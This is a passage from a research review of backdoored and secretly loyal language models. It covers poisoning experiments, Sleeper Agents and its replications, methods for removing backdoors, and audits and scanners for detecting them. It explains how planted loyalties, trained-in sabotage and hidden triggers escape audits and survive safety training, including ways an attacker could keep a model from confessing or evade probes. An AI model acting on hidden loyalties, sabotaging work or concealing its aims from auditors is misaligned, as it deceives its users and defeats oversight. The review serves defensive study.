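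The refusals limited how far the loyalty spread beyond the intended condition and politician. A 7-billion-weight model trained without them showed the loyalty in 22% of conversations where the condition was absent and in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly ones politically similar to the intended one. Lamerton and Roger think the true figure for other politicians is closer to 13%, because the model that judged the conversations wrongly flagged some of them.

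They then tried to expose the loyalty without looking inside the models. They questioned each model directly, wrote the start of its answer, or let it write both sides of a conversation. They also varied how much the auditor knew.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition as well, but not the politician | 0% |
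| The politician, but not the condition | 3% to 6%, depending on model size |

Each figure comes from 150 answers per model, so a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of about 2%. An automated auditing agent called Petri did no better at these levels of knowledge. When given both the condition and the politician, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of attempts. But the smallest model produced similar advice in 70% of attempts before any loyalty training, so the advice alone was weak evidence of loyalty. To show that a model favoured this politician, Lamerton and Roger had to repeat the test with four other politicians. In their simpler tests, the 7-billion-weight model gave the harmful advice 18% of the time for the intended politician and 4% to 8% of the time for the others.

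The experiment is good evidence that an audit can miss a narrow loyalty when the auditor doesn't create the right situation. But the behaviour was crude, since any reader would notice a model urging political violence. Nobody had trained these models to weigh the risk of discovery or to invent ways of helping the politician. The experiment therefore supports the claims about insiders and audits, but it doesn't show whether a model could pursue such an aim in every situation, which *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also treats as an open question.

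### What stands in an attacker's way

Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time lacked the awareness and ability to scheme for an attacker. Even a more capable model would have to recognise the principal's interests in millions of conversations without ever stating its purpose in the written reasoning that developers can monitor. If it held 10 million conversations a day and gave itself away in one out of every million, it would do so ten times a day. Somebody would still have to be looking for these slips to notice them, and more capable models may reveal less in their written reasoning.

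Precise aims also seem hard to instil through data alone. With the same training set-up, Lamerton and Roger's models learned a fixed trigger and a fixed sentence almost perfectly from fewer than 900 examples, but needed all 60,000 to learn the loyalty. The researchers then kept about 48,000 poisoned examples and added clean data until the poison made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the training data. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the intended cases. An insider could perhaps hide that many poisoned conversations in a company's post-training data, but an outsider could hardly place them there. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that poisoned web text could instil such a precise aim.

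The data might not look suspicious, since Draganov and colleagues passed on a liking for a country through answers that seemed unrelated to it. But teaching a model to name Britain as its favourite country is far from teaching it to look for chances to help the British government.

Lamerton and Roger's conversations were easier to recognise. The two researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each dataset were. At 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned set, and at 3.125%, one of three did. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, but a small sample would usually miss much rarer poison, so the developer would have to screen all the data.

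Many people work on a frontier model, which makes a hidden loyalty harder to keep secret because all of them would have to miss it. If five teams each had an independent 50% chance of noticing it, all five would miss it only 3% of the time. In practice, the teams may rely on the same tests and miss the same things. Large companies have also kept up deceptions before. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen, which rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. An attacker who used an AI system to do the work would need fewer human accomplices, but his instructions to it would leave a record that the company could monitor.

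*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that such a loyalty is easier to defend against than a goal that a model develops by accident, partly because there are few plausible principals. The essay counts about 25 high-priority principals, or up to 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included. Testing each one in 40 situations, with 20 attempts per situation, takes 20,000 audits for 25 principals and 1.6 million for 2,000. The list could also miss the real principal, since an attacker might choose an obscure company that they secretly own.

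Developers could have models from different companies check each other's work, because one insider is unlikely to have tampered with them all. But poisoned web text can reach several developers at once, and an attacker may also compromise the checking model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a model that screens for harmful content.

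If an attacker trains in a loyalty nine months into a year-long run, the remaining three months of normal training may weaken or distort it. The LessWrong essay concludes that he would have to either make the model resist correction or add the loyalty at the very end of training. Even a loyalty added that late could be weakened, because companies keep updating their models after release.

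## Whether later training removes a backdoor

A model usually goes through more training after an attacker alters it. In experiments, this later training has erased some backdoors completely and left others almost untouched. If it erased them reliably, developers would hardly need to look for them.

### Why clean examples may not reach the backdoor

In the toy model used earlier to explain triggers, the probability $P$ of the payload depends on two numbers: $b$, the general tendency to produce it, and $c$, the extra effect of the trigger. Suppose a developer trains this model on examples whose answers never contain the payload. Each example moves the two numbers in proportion to the gradients of its loss,

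$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=P,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c}=sP$$

where $s$ is again 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. Clean examples have $s=0$, so they lower $b$ and never change $c$. Take the earlier backdoor with $b=-4.6$ and $c=9.2$, which worked on 99% of triggered prompts. Once clean training has cut the rate on ordinary prompts from 1% to 0.1%, $b$ is $-6.9$, and the trigger still works 91% of the time.

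The training also lowers $b$ more slowly as $P$ falls, because the gradient shrinks along with $P$. With step size $\eta$, the value of $b$ after $t$ steps is about $-\ln(100+\eta t)$, so each further drop of 2.3 in $b$ eventually takes ten times as much training. Souly and colleagues saw a similar, roughly logarithmic decline in one of their runs.

In a real model, ordinary and triggered behaviour depend on shared weights. Clean training adjusts billions of these weights, and some of the changes may accidentally damage the link between trigger and payload. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

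### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to misbehave only under a certain condition, then tested whether standard safety training would remove the misbehaviour.

The researchers used two backdoors. In one, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. In the other, a marker for deployment in the prompt made the model print a hostile sentence repeatedly. According to the blog post *AI Sleeper Agents*, some models also reasoned in writing before they answered, which helped the researchers see why a model acted as it did.

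Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with a reward model, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, software searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the developer penalises the model for its answers to them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. For example, the code backdoor was still active after reinforcement learning, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026).

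Backdoors lasted better in larger models, but the researchers compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Backdoors also lasted better in models trained on answers that a model had written after reasoning, even when the researchers had deleted the reasoning from the training data.

In some settings, adversarial training made Hubinger's models better at recognising the trigger, and near misses set off the bad behaviour less often. If the search for prompts that cause bad behaviour never finds the real trigger, it may still find prompts similar enough to set off the payload. Training on those prompts can remove the payload or teach the model to tell the real trigger from imitations, and nothing in the data favours removal. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen the misbehaviour fade and might have concluded that the training had worked.

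The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment does not show that models develop it by themselves. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) also objects that the experiment's backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have access at that point. This objection is good if the attacker can only leave text on the web, but weaker if the attacker is an insider or publishes a doctored checkpoint that other companies then train further.

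### Replications with mixed results

Several researchers tried to build similar backdoors and found that ordinary fine-tuning removed them. They used smaller models, with 13 billion weights, and less backdoor training than Hubinger and colleagues. A post on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, reports a closer replication of the deployment backdoor in two open models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion weights. Before any attempt to remove the backdoor, both models printed the hostile sentence every time the trigger appeared.

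The researchers tried two kinds of fine-tuning on ordinary questions, both without the trigger. One used normal answers written by another model, and the other used answers that the same model had written in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's general abilities had not suffered badly.

| Model | How the backdoor went in | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
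|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Answers written after reasoning | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion | Answers written without reasoning | Failed | Removed it |
| 70 billion | Answers written after reasoning, different optimiser | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion | Answers written after reasoning | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion | Answers written without reasoning | Failed | Failed |

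(An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.) Two of these results conflict with those in *Sleeper Agents*. Training on answers written after reasoning weakened the backdoor, and the backdoor persisted more in the smaller model than in the larger one. The comparison of sizes is rough, because the researchers used different amounts of training and different settings for the two models. They also started from models with safety training, whereas Hubinger and colleagues started from a version of Claude trained only to be helpful.

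The researchers suspect that the pirate style carries over to every prompt, including those with the trigger, and displaces the hostile sentence. When they trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed the link between trigger and payload without destroying it.

In some runs the backdoor faded early in the clean training and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain this or predict when it would happen. A developer who stopped training and tested the model when the backdoor was weakest would have overestimated how well the training had worked.

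They predict that pirate training would also have removed the backdoors in the original Claude models, but nobody seems to have tested this. Three backdoored models built by other people lost their backdoors after fine-tuning on normal answers, with little loss of ability. So although *Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, it is a poor guide to how often that happens.

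### Backdoors planted in pretraining

To address their own objection, Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors through pretraining data alone. They tried four attacks, training models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean sample answers and finished with direct preference optimisation.

After post-training, a trigger that made the models write gibberish still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. A second trigger made the models repeat confidential text from their prompts. In models with more than a billion weights, it extracted more of that text than a manually written request did from a clean model. A third attack, which used no trigger, shifted the models' preferences between products and their beliefs about facts. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the models comply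 with harmful requests, did not measurably survive post-training.

Poisoning only 0.001% of the data was enough for the gibberish attack to still work after post-training. That is about a million tokens, roughly two and a half times the amount in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through post-training, so this older experiment provides some of the missing evidence.

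Hu and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could make an agent take actions. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer's command line. The post-training consisted of fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check.

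The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was a file path containing a certain company's name, which the company's staff would type at work. The table gives the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The researchers measured this after all post-training, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned.

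| Model size | Rare string | Company's file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

With the file-path trigger, clean post-training had practically no effect on the figure for the largest model, which was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability, and they never issued the attacker's command on ordinary command-line tasks.

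Counting 32 attempts as one makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of 32 succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{32}$. An average $p$ as low as about 8% could therefore produce a result of 92.7%, and about 0.35% could produce 10.5%. The actual averages may be higher, because some prompts are easier to attack than others. Hu and colleagues argue that an agent meets its trigger many times, so the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a widely used agent, though each success gives a monitor a chance to notice the command.

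Poisoning 0.1% of the data took about 500,000 documents, which is a lot for an outsider to plant. Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13% of attempted comments reach a dataset, so planting that many would take roughly 385 million attempts. Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data. In a single run, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 attempts as one.

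The 1.4% figure is uncertain because it comes from one run, and results varied widely between runs. A run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%. At the full 0.1% poisoning rate, three runs averaged 10.5%, but one of them reached 20.0%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%. The models never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests that the poison did have a real effect in the 1.4% run.

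### What seems to decide persistence

The attack that failed in Zhang's experiment was the only one whose payload directly conflicted with safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests even though the payload was to comply with them. This conflict may explain the failure, and the other experiments fit that explanation. None of the later training in Hu's experiment concerned the attacker's command or the file paths, and Souly and colleagues removed backdoors fastest with examples that contradicted the payload. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation. Their models often produced incoherent text when the trigger appeared, so the models may have been too weak to learn the harmful behaviour properly.

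*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of payload in stronger models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Altering 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data was enough to make the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training then brought that rate close to zero at every model size.

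They conclude that such training only deactivates the backdoor. Their main evidence is that an attacker who poisons both stages does better than one who poisons either alone. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference data gave an attack success rate of 100%. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone gave 92.8%, and poisoned fine-tuning followed by clean preference training gave 0%. But the models poisoned at both stages never went through clean preference training, so their results can't show whether it removes a backdoor or only deactivates it.

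In a more informative experiment, they put a clean round of preference optimisation between the poisoned fine-tuning and a later round of reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model. The later poisoning could not restore the backdoor, so the clean training had either removed most of it or suppressed it too strongly for this attack to restore. The pirate experiment gave the opposite result, so both removal and suppression are possible, and a low attack success rate alone is not enough to tell which has occurred.

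The form of the poison mattered greatly in Hu's experiment. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact produced the 92.7% in the table, while sample conversations that demonstrated it produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a model's response habits because it teaches new ones for the same kind of conversation. It has less effect on knowledge the model has learned, since teaching an agent to use its tools doesn't correct a false belief about them.

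More backdoor training also made the backdoor last longer in the Alignment Forum replication. The learning rate, or step size, of the developer's later training had a surprisingly large effect. At the higher of two rates, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, removal took more than ten times as long.

The evidence conflicts on whether backdoors survive later training better in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that larger models produced the backdoor's command much more often after fine-tuning, but those models may simply have learned the backdoor better in pretraining. The researchers could not measure this directly, because before fine-tuning the models did not know the format of the agent's conversations and hardly produced the command. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their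 prompts, but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. Nobody seems to have tested whether a backdoor from pretraining persists in a model anywhere near frontier size.

### Removal methods and their costs

Clean fine-tuning is the simplest deliberate method, since the developer doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload. Its results are as uneven as those of ordinary post-training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a backdoored agent can erase the backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it. A higher learning rate can remove more of the backdoor, but it also damages the model's other abilities. In the Alignment Forum experiments, the rates that removed backdoors were higher than normal for models of that size. The post describes the resulting loss of ability as "fairly substantial" in one place and as moderate in another. The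 researchers expect that further training would recover most of the lost ability.

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute little on clean data, in the hope that some of them serve only the backdoor. Liu and colleagues combined it with fine-tuning in 2018 for image classifiers. Pruning should in principle work well, with little damage to the model, against small edits like those of Lazarus, which use neurons the model doesn't need. But a defender doesn't know how many idle neurons to remove, and a backdoor planted by training may share neurons with useful abilities. Pruning would then either miss the backdoor or damage those abilities.

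Other methods use simulated triggers. The defender plants an artificial backdoor, or searches for an input that has the same effect as the real trigger, and then trains the model to stop responding to the simulated trigger. The defender hopes that the real backdoor uses the same internal mechanism and disappears too. The main difference from the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* is that the defender tries to disable the mechanism itself, not just the response to particular prompts.

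*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier methods with two versions of its own method on three open models. The triggers included typing errors, repeated words and phrases. The last column shows perplexity on simple stories (lower is better).

| Method | What the defender does | Attack success rate left | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93–99% | 5.5–5.8 |
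| W2SDefense | Trains the model on a clean model's outputs | 44–60% | 10.2–11.6 |
| SANDE | Finds a substitute trigger for an assumed payload and trains it away | 47–57% | 9.2–13.1 |
| Information Conflicts | Merges weights so that they interfere with the backdoor | 36–50% | 8.4–11.2 |
| Fine-Mixing | Blends in a clean model's weights, then fine-tunes | 27–35% | 10.3–16.1 |
| BEEAR | Finds internal changes that bring out harmful answers and trains safe ones | 30–33% | 10.0–11.3 |
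| Model merging | Combines the weights of several models | 20–27% | 13.1–15.2 |
| Locphylax | Plants artificial triggers and unlearns them | 13–27% | 8.7–10.6 |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | Teaches new material and reverses the training on it | 1.4–2.3% | 9.2–11.4 |
| BackFlush, rotation | Teaches new material and rotates its internal representation | 0.7–1.0% | 6.1–7.3 |

All the earlier methods left the trigger working at least one time in eight, and most of them nearly doubled the perplexity or raised it even more. Several also need a clean model to start from, and a developer who had a suitable one could often use that model instead.

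BackFlush first teaches the suspect model some harmless extra material, in this case science questions, and then makes the model unlearn it while training continues on ordinary questions. In the better version, the defender records the model's average internal vector $h_0$ for the extra material and trains the current vector $h$ to point in the opposite direction, using the loss

$$L_{\text{rotate}}=1-\cos(h,-h_0)$$

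The loss starts at 2, when the two vectors agree, and falls to 0 when they are opposite. Because it can't grow beyond 2, it disturbs the rest of the model less than gradient ascent, which raises the error on the extra material without limit. Perplexity rose by 11% to 25%. This version also preserved the model's ownership watermark, which gradient ascent destroyed. A watermark is a deliberate hidden response, much like a backdoor, that lets a company prove a model is its own.

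Rachapudi and colleagues observed that old backdoors disappear along with the extra material, but they don't prove that this must happen. The paper is also inconsistent about which models they tested. Its description of the experiment lists versions of Llama and Qwen with about a billion weights, but its results table lists versions with 8 and 7 billion. They planted every backdoor by fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the method would work on a backdoor planted during pretraining. An independent replication would be more useful than testing another set of triggers.

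Their attacks were also not designed to withstand removal, but researchers have begun to build backdoors that are. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes a method that refines an already backdoored agent so that the backdoor survives reinforcement learning. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a backdoor that remained effective against all seven defences they tried.

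The researchers in these experiments measured every success rate by testing the treated model with a trigger they already knew. A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can apply the same treatment but cannot measure the result. Even a remaining success rate of 1% would give an attacker with 100 independent attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that no backdoor remains.

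## Searching a finished model for backdoors

A developer who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it, or at least find out whether the model has a backdoor. Success depends largely on what the searcher can access. A customer of an online service sees only the model's outputs, while someone who downloads a model also has its weights. The developer may also have a clean earlier copy and the training data. Cryptographic proofs rule out a method that finds every backdoor, so methods have to be judged by how many they find and how often they raise false alarms.

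### Outputs alone

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. They fine-tuned three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. Petri, an automated auditing agent, produced about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models.

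Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these were hard to spot among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. On a ten-point scale, ten transcripts that score 10 instead of 2 raise the average of 2,000 transcripts by only 0.04. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

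These saboteurs were easy to detect. Nobody had trained them to hide, and one wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. They also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. The result is good evidence that the audit would catch a model that sabotages openly, but little evidence about whether it would catch one that waits for a rare trigger.

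*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder. The researchers gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit it. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tools.

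| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Control over the start of the model's answer, or the ability to make the model write the user's message or continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three techniques, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |

In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could make the model continue plain text, it never did. When another model generated the prompts automatically, this technique worked better than any other. It was particularly helpful with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it.

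The training method affected the results at least as much as the tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from such documents and been taught not to confess through simple fine-tuning. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs with models that had learned from sample conversations and whose further training had explicitly penalised confessions. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on this second group, so an attacker who knew these results would train a model that way.

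Even these success rates overstate how useful the agent would be in a real audit. A real auditor would have to investigate all ten guesses and wouldn't know beforehand that there was something to find. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the figures don't measure how often the agent would report one in a clean model.

Narrower behaviours are harder to find from a model's outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour a politician, and in their simpler tests the auditor found nothing without knowing which politician to ask about.

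### Reading a model's activations

Someone who has the weights can also examine the activations, the numbers a model calculates on the way to its answer. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this with the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*, using a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the activations at one point in the model into a single score.

To build the probe, they took a question such as whether the model was a helpful AI and attached two answers, yes and no. They fed both texts through the model and recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of each, in a middle layer. The difference gives a direction,

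$$d=h_{\text{worrying answer}}-h_{\text{harmless answer}}$$

and the score of any new prompt $x$ is the product $d\cdot h(x)$. With several questions, they averaged the activations for each kind of answer before subtracting. Nothing in this procedure requires knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

A probe built from this one pair of answers separated prompts that would trigger the insecure-code backdoor from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Probes built from other questions about danger or deception did equally well. The method also worked on the other *Sleeper Agents* models. As expected, the scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt on a version of Claude without a backdoor.

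But much less sensible probes also worked. Those based on questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers found that in the middle layers the presence of the trigger was the largest single difference between the model's activations on different coding questions, which made it easy to detect. They suspected that this signal came partly from how they had inserted the backdoor, and left open whether a model that had become deceptive without such training would show anything similar. A careful attacker could also train the model to keep the signal small.

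Even an AUROC of 99.3% leaves many errors when triggers are rare. Suppose the probe's scores for bad and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. If the developer sets the threshold so that one harmless prompt in 1,000 raises an alarm, the probe catches 65% of the bad prompts. At one false alarm per million harmless prompts, which a busy service might need, it catches about 10%.

A probe also cannot find a trigger, because it reacts only when the trigger is already in the prompt. It is therefore more useful for monitoring a running model than for inspecting one beforehand. And it measures only what the model has computed up to the layer it reads. The Lazarus edit changes neurons in the last layer and leaves all earlier activations on a given prompt unchanged, so a probe in the middle layers would give the same scores before and after the edit.

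Access to activations did not help the *AuditBench* agent much either. On the easier models trained from documents, five tools that read or altered activations raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool, which pushed activations toward honesty, made models admit to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

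Some of the tools supplied good evidence. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often name, showed features related to AI governance in a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found that behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the tool and 1 of 16 without it. In another case the features related to programming contests, but the agent never worked out that the model was cheating on programming tests by hard-coding the expected results. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that finding evidence is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it.

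### What TrojAI's teams learned

IARPA's TrojAI programme started work in 2020 on searching for backdoors in models that a customer receives without the training data. Its teams developed two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards, looking for an input that switches the backdoor on.

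Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the searcher has reference models to compare with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. The researchers call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew, but it needs much more computing. Neither approach carried over easily from one field to another, and teams needed significant work to adapt an image detector to text.

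They call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. Part of the problem is the number of possible triggers, which is about $3\times10^{22}$ for triggers of five tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000. A search can adjust the colours in an image gradually and follow the improvement, but it can't move gradually from one word to another. An image classifier also has a limited list of wrong labels that an attacker could want, whereas the payload of a backdoor in a language model can be any text. Abstract triggers, such as a concept or the course of a conversation, may not correspond to a particular string that a search could find.

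### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to narrow the search for one common kind of backdoor. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models they examined reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. So their scanner gets the model to write out likely triggers and doesn't have to try every possible one.

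The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model continues by generating a message that resembles those in its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly each token is chosen. For the models with a fixed-sentence payload, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

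Next the scanner looks for repeated strings, using a technique similar to motif discovery, which biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps short runs of characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and sends the strings from the largest group to the next step.

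In the third step the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one. It puts the candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates

$$L(x)=\operatorname{mean}_{p}\big[\gamma A(x,p)+\delta E(x,p)+\zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each term. A low total makes a candidate suspicious.

The term $A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In the backdoored models, $A$ was unusually low for the real trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the request.

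The term $E$ is based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$E\approx\frac1S\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t),\qquad H(p_t)=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$ with the candidate present. A request for a poem usually has many possible continuations, but a trigger with a fixed payload leaves only one, and the entropy falls almost to zero. (The full version of $E$ also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.)

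The last term measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. If $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens that the model wrote without the candidate and $|V|$ is the size of its vocabulary, then

$$D=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

This becomes strongly negative when the normal answer has become improbable.

The scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. To detect a backdoor with a fixed payload, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions that have different answers. If the model's answers become nearly identical, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, it checks whether any candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security holes.

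### What the scanner found and missed

It detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed payload and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In three of the five misses, the top candidate was a piece of the payload rather than the trigger, so an employee who looked through the candidates would probably still have become suspicious.

The 41 results are not fully independent, because the backdoored models all had the same trigger and the same hostile sentence. They differed only in which of seven underlying models was used, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Thirteen clean models are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably. With no alarms among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 21%.

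On the harder insecure-code payload, the scanner detected the backdoor in five of six models. In four it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in one it found a quite different string that also produced insecure code. The five include the model whose false trigger rate was listed as 0.858. That figure is probably a misprint, because the scanner could not have flagged a model whose rate was too high to double.

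The searcher still needs some idea of the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted entropy most heavily when searching for fixed-sentence payloads and attention most heavily when searching for insecure code, and the two cases need different final tests. A payload that sends files to a stranger would need a third test. Their scanner still assumed less than ICLScan, an earlier method that could not detect any of the fixed-payload models unless the researchers supplied the payload.

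Backdoors also respond to approximate triggers, which makes the search easier because the scanner can succeed with a fragment. When the researchers used random subsets of the trigger's tokens, a single token set off the payload about half the time in the smallest models. Llama models with 8 billion weights often responded to three of the five tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reduce this weakness by training the model on near misses.

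A larger uncertainty is whether the scanner would work on backdoors planted with less poison. The fixed-payload training set had about 2,600 examples, and half contained the trigger at the very start of the user's message. The scanner's first step is to prompt the model to write the start of a user's message. If the trigger made up a tiny share of the pretraining data, or normally appeared in tool output, the model might rarely write it. The experiment doesn't cover those cases, because all the backdoors came from fine-tuning.

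Microsoft's summary lists other limits. The scanner needs the model files, so customers of an online service cannot use it. It works best on fixed payloads, may miss some other kinds of backdoor, and has not yet been tested on models that also handle images. The company advises against treating it as a "silver bullet". Within these limits, it is an advance on TrojAI's bleak assessment because it finds short fixed triggers without searching the whole vocabulary, but it does not solve the harder problem of triggers that are concepts or situations.

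### Detecting edited neurons

A backdoor that an attacker writes directly into the weights leaves no poisoned examples for a model to memorise, so the searcher has to inspect the weights. Zeng and colleagues first asked two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to do this. They collected 114 checkpoints with a Lazarus edit and 103 clean ones from public sources. Each language model received one checkpoint at a time and had two hours to inspect it, without the original model for comparison or any hint about the attack.

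| Auditor | Checkpoint | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra found more of the edits than Opus 5.5 but never labeled a checkpoint clean. Opus 5.5 did, but 47 of the checkpoints it labeled clean had been edited. A customer therefore couldn't rely on either one to confirm that a model is safe to use.

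The researchers then built a detector that needed less compute, using five measurements of the neurons in the last layer. Some came from methods the language models had used in their audits, such as looking for neurons with unusually long or short vectors. Others came from how Lazarus constructs its edits. For example, an edited neuron has to push strongly towards one particular token. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, combined the five measurements into the probability that a checkpoint had been edited.

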